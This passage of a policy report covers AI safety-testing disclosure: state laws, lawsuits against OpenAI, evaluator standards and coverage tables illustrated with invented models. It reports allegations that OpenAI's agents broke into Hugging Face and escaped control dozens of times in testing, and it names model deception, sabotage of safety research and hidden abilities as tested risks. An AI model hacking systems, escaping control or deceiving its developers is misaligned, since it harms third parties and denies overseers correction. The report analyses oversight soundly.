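Federal law could still displace the state laws. Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Overriding one would normally take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

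Duball reports that earlier attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI rules had not stopped states from legislating, and that Congress was at an impasse at the end of September. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that a comprehensive AI bill had still not passed in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, although the company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert suggested that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by holding back its competitors.

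### Alleged breaches

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. At that risk level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

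OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), the company said the protections are needed only when a model has both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI had already said this in the safety report released with the model.

This dispute shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules. If a company's framework is vague, the company can argue afterwards about what it meant. It could similarly say that it never promised to run a test whose result outsiders are looking for.

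A much larger case began on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The case centres on the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Barmann, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that its experiments were under strict control. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

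OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The state has not yet proved its allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Even if the count of 80 is right, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of those incidents. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports of such incidents are also confidential.

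Two other lawsuits are less directly about missing results. According to Duball, the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for allegedly releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, which is closer to a complaint about failing to run tests than about withholding results.

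None of these disputes centres on an unpublished test score. That may be because companies publish what the law requires, or because outsiders can't complain about a result they don't know exists. None of the four instruments includes a public list of planned tests, similar to the registers of clinical trials in medicine.

| Instrument | Could a reader tell a test not run from a result not published? | Would refused access show? |
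|---|---|---|
| EU code | No, though the AI Office often could | Not to the public. The AI Office must get a reason if no outsider tested the model |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer redacts a result and explains why | Partly. The developer must say how far outsiders were involved, but not whom it refused |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California, unless the regulator's rules go further | As in California, with the same exception |
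| White House Accord | No | No |

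## What should developers and evaluators disclose about gaps?

Researchers have proposed several reporting formats that go beyond legal requirements. Most require fuller descriptions of the tests a report includes, which is useful but doesn't help readers find out about tests the report leaves out.

### What the existing formats ask for

The most detailed reporting format, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM as a checklist to three developers' reports. Under STREAM, developers should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how many times they ran the test, and what happened under other test conditions. They should also report what result would have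 changed their conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

All of this applies only to tests that are in the report. A developer could run ten biology tests, describe only the best three perfectly, and not lose a mark on STREAM's summary checklist.

Audit cards describe the circumstances of a test. Staufer and colleagues want reports to cover who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The card should also state whether anyone will repeat the test and what change to the model would make the result out of date. Of the 20 reports they scored, 17 gave no information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid. These included all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so outside evaluators did no better than developers.

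A report would get full marks for review under Staufer and colleagues' audit-card scoring rule if it stated that nobody had reviewed its methods and explained why. In the social-impact survey, a report would have received no credit for stating that it had no evaluation on a topic. The audit-card rule suits missing results better because it gives people a reason to disclose a gap. But it measures only openness, so a badly run evaluation can score well.

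Both formats depend on somebody filling them in. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues built software that does most of this automatically from public sources. It flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that only one party has reported and scores that disagree. For the median benchmark, it found 10.7% of the documentation it looks for. The software can show that a cell is blank but not why, because it uses only published information. Reuel and colleagues leave it to pre-registration systems to cover pilot runs, plans made before a test and changes made partway through it.

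In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators settle their goals, design and plan, register them before running the tests, and later explain any departures. Evaluators may revise the plan as they learn more, as long as they document the change. Readers can then see if a planned test is missing from the final report. Carro and colleagues complain that some of the largest developers reveal very little in recent system cards about why they include certain benchmarks, or whether they tried others and didn't report them.

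Registering a plan in advance is especially important for experiments with AI agents. An evaluator who can choose among three scaffolds, two spending limits and two scoring methods has 12 ways to run the same test, and could try several before deciding which one counts. Agent tests also break often, and an evaluator who finds a faulty tool while reading transcripts partway through may reasonably fix it. But if evaluators look for faults only when a score surprises them, the repairs will push results towards what they expected. A registered plan with a dated list of repairs would let readers check for this.

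Formats of this kind have rarely caught on. Reuel and colleagues describe most of them as "proposals on paper". The main exception is the model card, which also began as an academic proposal. *Evaluation Cards* is in operation and includes results from 30 organisations, but a developer's results can appear there even if the developer hasn't adopted the format. PREP-Eval's authors have tried it on six examples of their own. Two of the authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, so at least some people at the regulator that receives developers' reports know about the protocol.

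### A standard for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist covers, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

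Conflicts of interest can cause missing results because an evaluator who wants to please a developer can leave out an awkward test without writing anything false. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 would miss many such conflicts. AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs. METR accurately answered "No" to it in its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's link for the job talks leads to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the AEF-1 checklist required, but a less candid evaluator could have left the talks out. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous four years, and AEF-1 could include a similar question.

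AEF-1 also relies on disclosure where other fields would restrict what a person can do. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence about whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

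The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It asked embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work. It asked companies to limit non-disclosure agreements, and to redact only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. It also asked companies to let evaluators make public any disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff.

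The letter cites work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption of AEF-1. That is a start, though all three are evaluators and one of them runs the Forum. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the letter as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

### Thin where it matters most

The evidence so far suggests that disclosure is often weakest for the results that safety claims depend on most. A public benchmark usually comes with a paper explaining it, and outsiders can rerun it. The tests behind a release decision are often private, and the developer chooses and runs them and interprets the results. Yet *Evaluation Cards* found that the gap in reporting basic settings was widest for developers' own results on their own models. In the biology reports that Reed and colleagues checked, no developer explained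 what result would have changed its mind.

Some gaps in reporting have a good explanation, since the most serious tests also contain the most dangerous detail. But developers could disclose whether they ran a test, and how many times, without helping anyone make a weapon.

### Eight short disclosures

Most of the uncertainty about missing results would disappear if developers, evaluators and authors of rankings published the following:

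| Who | What to publish | What readers would no longer have to guess | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | a list of expected tests, with a result or a reason for each | whether it withheld a result or never ran the test | an auditor with the test logs |
| Developer | the number of versions and runs behind each score | how much of the score is luck | an auditor with the test logs |
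| Developer | the exact version and safeguards tested | which product the score describes | outsiders, if they can repeat the test |
| Developer | a date for each late result | whether the result is late or never coming | anyone |
| Evaluator | the access it asked for and received | whether it found nothing or couldn't look | the developer |
| Evaluator | who could edit or block its report | whether the developer shaped the text | anyone, if the contract is public |
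| Evaluator | the models it didn't test, and why | whether it avoided some models | anyone, for the list; the reasons are harder |
| Author of a ranking | coverage and a tipping point beside each score | how far the order depends on missing results | anyone with the public scores |

The first item is a coverage table, which does the most to explain missing results. The others are mostly a line or two each.

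Readers can correct a score if they know how many versions the developer tested. In the earlier example of a developer that published the best of ten equally good versions, a reader who knew about the ten could add as much as 2 points back to the score. Developers test far too many snapshots during training to report on each one, but they could state the number and the rule for choosing among them, such as "the highest of 12 snapshots".

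Developers and evaluators should disclose the exact version of the test as well as the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI changed a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into one with open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well be an improvement, but a score on the new test can't be compared with a rival's score on the old one, so the new test should have its own row in a coverage table.

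### A coverage table for an invented model

Suppose a regulator expects developers to run six tests that each measure how often a model behaves harmfully. The developer of one model, Birch, publishes all six results. The developer of another, Larch, publishes an ordinary system card with three results and later adds a coverage table. All of Larch's results are for the released version with its safeguards on.

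| Test | Birch | Larch's system card | Larch's coverage table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 4% | 3% | 3%, one run |
| Jailbreaks | 9% | 5% | 5%, 8%, 9% and 10% in four runs |
| Prompt injection | 6% | 4% | 4%, one run |
| Data leaks | 5% | – | not run, no staff available; due 1 March |
| Help with biology | 3% | – | run; score withheld as dangerous; a government institute confirms it is below 4% |
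| Sabotage | 15% | – | run; score withheld, "under review" |

A reader with only the system card sees an average of 4% for Larch and 7% for Birch. Larch's three missing results would have to average more than 10% to reverse that order, and Birch averaged only 7.7% on the same tests. Larch therefore looks safer, though a suspicious reader might treat all three missing results as evidence against it.

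The coverage table shows that the jailbreak score of 5% was the best of four runs that averaged 8%. Using that 8% raises Larch's average on the three published tests to 5%. The biology result is no longer worrying. The data-leak test is missing for a reason unrelated to its result, so it is fair to assume a rate like the others, say 5%.

The remaining missing result is Larch's sabotage rate. Birch's six rates add up to 42. Larch's three published rates add up to 15, and the biology and data-leak tests add at most another 9 or so. Larch would therefore be the more dangerous model if its sabotage rate were above about 18%, which is quite possible, since Birch scored 15% on that test. Larch's developer knows the rate and has given no proper reason for withholding it.

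A reader who trusted the system card should now be less sure that Larch is safer. Anyone who was suspicious of all three blanks can stop worrying about two of them, and both readers would know which missing number to ask for.

### False and vague reasons

This assumes that the coverage table is true. Larch's developer could have written "not run" beside sabotage, and readers would have treated the gap as harmless. In the example based on Dye's model, 30 developers hid bad results, and readers could not tell them apart from another 30 who had never run the test. If nobody could check the label "not run", all 60 would use it and readers would learn nothing from it.

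An auditor could check the label easily, because automated tests leave logs and bills. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, who could compare the table with those records. In Europe, the AI Office could compare a signatory's public table with the results the company has to send it. The auditors and the AI Office would only need to state that the table is accurate or name the inaccurate rows, without publishing the underlying results.

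Even without an audit, a developer takes a bigger risk by falsely reporting a test as "not run" than by leaving it out of its system card. A developer can't be accused of lying for leaving a test out, but "not run" is a factual statement that a former employee could contradict. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might also cover a false entry.

Vague reasons are easier to deal with. Developers could choose from a fixed list of reasons, such as cost, the lack of a suitable test, details too dangerous to publish, a confidentiality agreement or a result still to come. The list would allow "under review" only with a date for the result. If the result was not published by then, anyone could add it to a public list of overdue results, as the Oxford group does for clinical trials. Developers might choose very distant dates, so it would make sense to require any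 outstanding results before they release their next major model.

### Results too dangerous to publish

Some safety results would help an attacker, but the fact that a test exists rarely would. Anyone planning to misuse a large model already assumes that its developer has tested whether it can help someone make biological weapons. So the developer can list the test and leave out the score. If the subject of a test is secret, the developer's table of tests can still include a row for "one test withheld for national security".

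If developers use the label "withheld as dangerous" only when a model does something dangerous, the label can reveal a bad result. One solution is to withhold that kind of score for every model. Another, which McCaslin and colleagues recommend, is to give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the model report, as in Larch's biology row.

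Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly argues for giving evaluators access to material the company can't publish because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators then publish their evidence and conclusions. By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

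Developers can also publish outside statements selectively. If a developer publishes the institute's statement only when it is reassuring, the missing statements will be the unfavorable ones. To prevent this, the developer would need to promise before the test to publish the statement regardless of its findings, and the institute would need to be free to publish it if the developer does not.

### Small developers, and testing less

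Small developers who can't afford the tests on someone else's list wouldn't have to run them, because "not run, too expensive" is a complete entry in a coverage table. Filling in six rows takes little time, and counting runs is easy if the testing software does it. The longer formats take more work. AEF-1 alone is about 19 pages, while Bak-Coleman points out that medical journal editors' conflict-of-interest policy is about one page.

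The greater harm may be to a small developer's reputation, since customers could treat every "not run" as a failure. Customers should be less certain about a model that hasn't been tested, but they shouldn't assume it would have failed. Rating openness separately from safety would help, because a small developer could then get full marks for openness with an honest table that contains few results.

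Large developers might react by testing less. If a bad result has to appear in the table as "run, withheld", a company worried about bad results is safest not running the test, and an auditor would confirm its entry saying that the test wasn't run. An outside list of expected tests limits this because each skipped test leaves a visible gap, whereas developers who wrote their own lists could leave off the awkward tests.

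Disclosing a gap won't always embarrass a developer into running the missing test. If outsiders could run the test themselves, the developer has a reason to learn the result first. If they can't, disclosure rules would have to come with a duty to run certain tests, like the one in the EU's code of practice.

### Letting evaluators describe their own limits

An evaluator's report also needs something like a coverage table. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators state which risks they are testing for and in what contexts their results apply. For example, an evaluation that represents typical users may be little help in judging what a malicious expert could do. Readers can then compare the results with what the evaluator set out to learn and see what is missing.

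Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI is a working example of how to disclose gaps. Apollo may tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions, and it plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo's head of research has complained that its access covers only part of one model's training. If that doesn't change, Apollo could answer its question about training for that part only. It could mark its other three questions, about tests, internal use and the model's written reasoning, "not assessed" and list the access it had asked for next to them.

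Without that list, a reader might assume that Apollo had found no problem with internal use if a report never mentions it. Nobody yet knows how OpenAI would react to an unflattering list.

Apollo Research has also proposed that embedded evaluations try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. This would make gaps easier to spot, since every claim would need either a verdict or an explanation of why there isn't one.

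METR already publishes some of this. For its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had a veto over their review and that they had made minor changes after the company commented on a draft. Readers can learn a good deal from these few sentences about how far to trust the text.

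But readers won't see a disclosure in a report that the developer blocks. If Anthropic had used its veto, the sentence about the veto would have gone unpublished with the rest of the review. Evaluators could help readers notice missing reports by announcing each assessment when it starts, with its questions and an expected date, a simple form of pre-registration. OpenAI and its four assessors have at least made their current projects public.

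### Evaluators who want to be invited back

An evaluator that publishes a list of the requests a developer refused may not be invited back. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a framework for analysing who is able to do evaluations, describes how researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also notes calls for a "safe harbour" that would legally protect such work. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop developers from using future access to influence current findings.

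Contracts can help. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators agree on access rights before the work starts, so that the developer can't narrow them after evaluators find something worrying. They also suggest rotating evaluators, mainly to stop them from getting too close to the company. An evaluator who expects to be replaced anyway also has less to lose by publishing an awkward list. In its letter, the Forum adds that evaluators need funding that continues even if they reach unflattering conclusions.

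It would also help if every evaluator published the same short access statement after every evaluation. Reporting a refused request would then be routine, and no developer could treat it as a personal accusation. This works only if nearly all evaluators take part, because a developer could otherwise choose one that asks for less and discloses less. Developers will be tempted to do this as long as they choose their own evaluators, so a regulator or another outside body may eventually have to choose for them.

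Evaluators take less risk when they explain which models they did not test and why, and some already do. CAREFUL-Bench reports that the budget had run out, and Apollo gave its reasons for declining to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can draw quite different conclusions depending on whether the evaluator couldn't afford the test, the developer refused it, or the evaluator wouldn't have trusted the result.

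### Coverage beside every score

Authors of rankings don't need anyone's permission to show how much is missing. They could print the coverage next to each average, along with how bad the missing results would have to be for the model to lose its place. Using the average of the four jailbreak runs, and no other information from the coverage table, a ranking of the two invented models would look like this:

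| Rank | Model | Average | Coverage | What would change the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larch | 5% | 3 of 6 | missing results that average above 9% |
| 2 | Birch | 7% | 6 of 6 | – |

Readers need a comparison to judge whether 9% is likely. Birch averaged 7.7% on the three tests Larch is missing, so Larch would lose first place if it did only slightly worse than Birch on them. In a longer ranking, the author could compare each model with the one directly below it.

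Many readers will look only at the rank, whatever the author prints beside it. When such a small difference in the missing results would reverse the order, the author could list the two models as tied until Larch's developer publishes the sabotage result.
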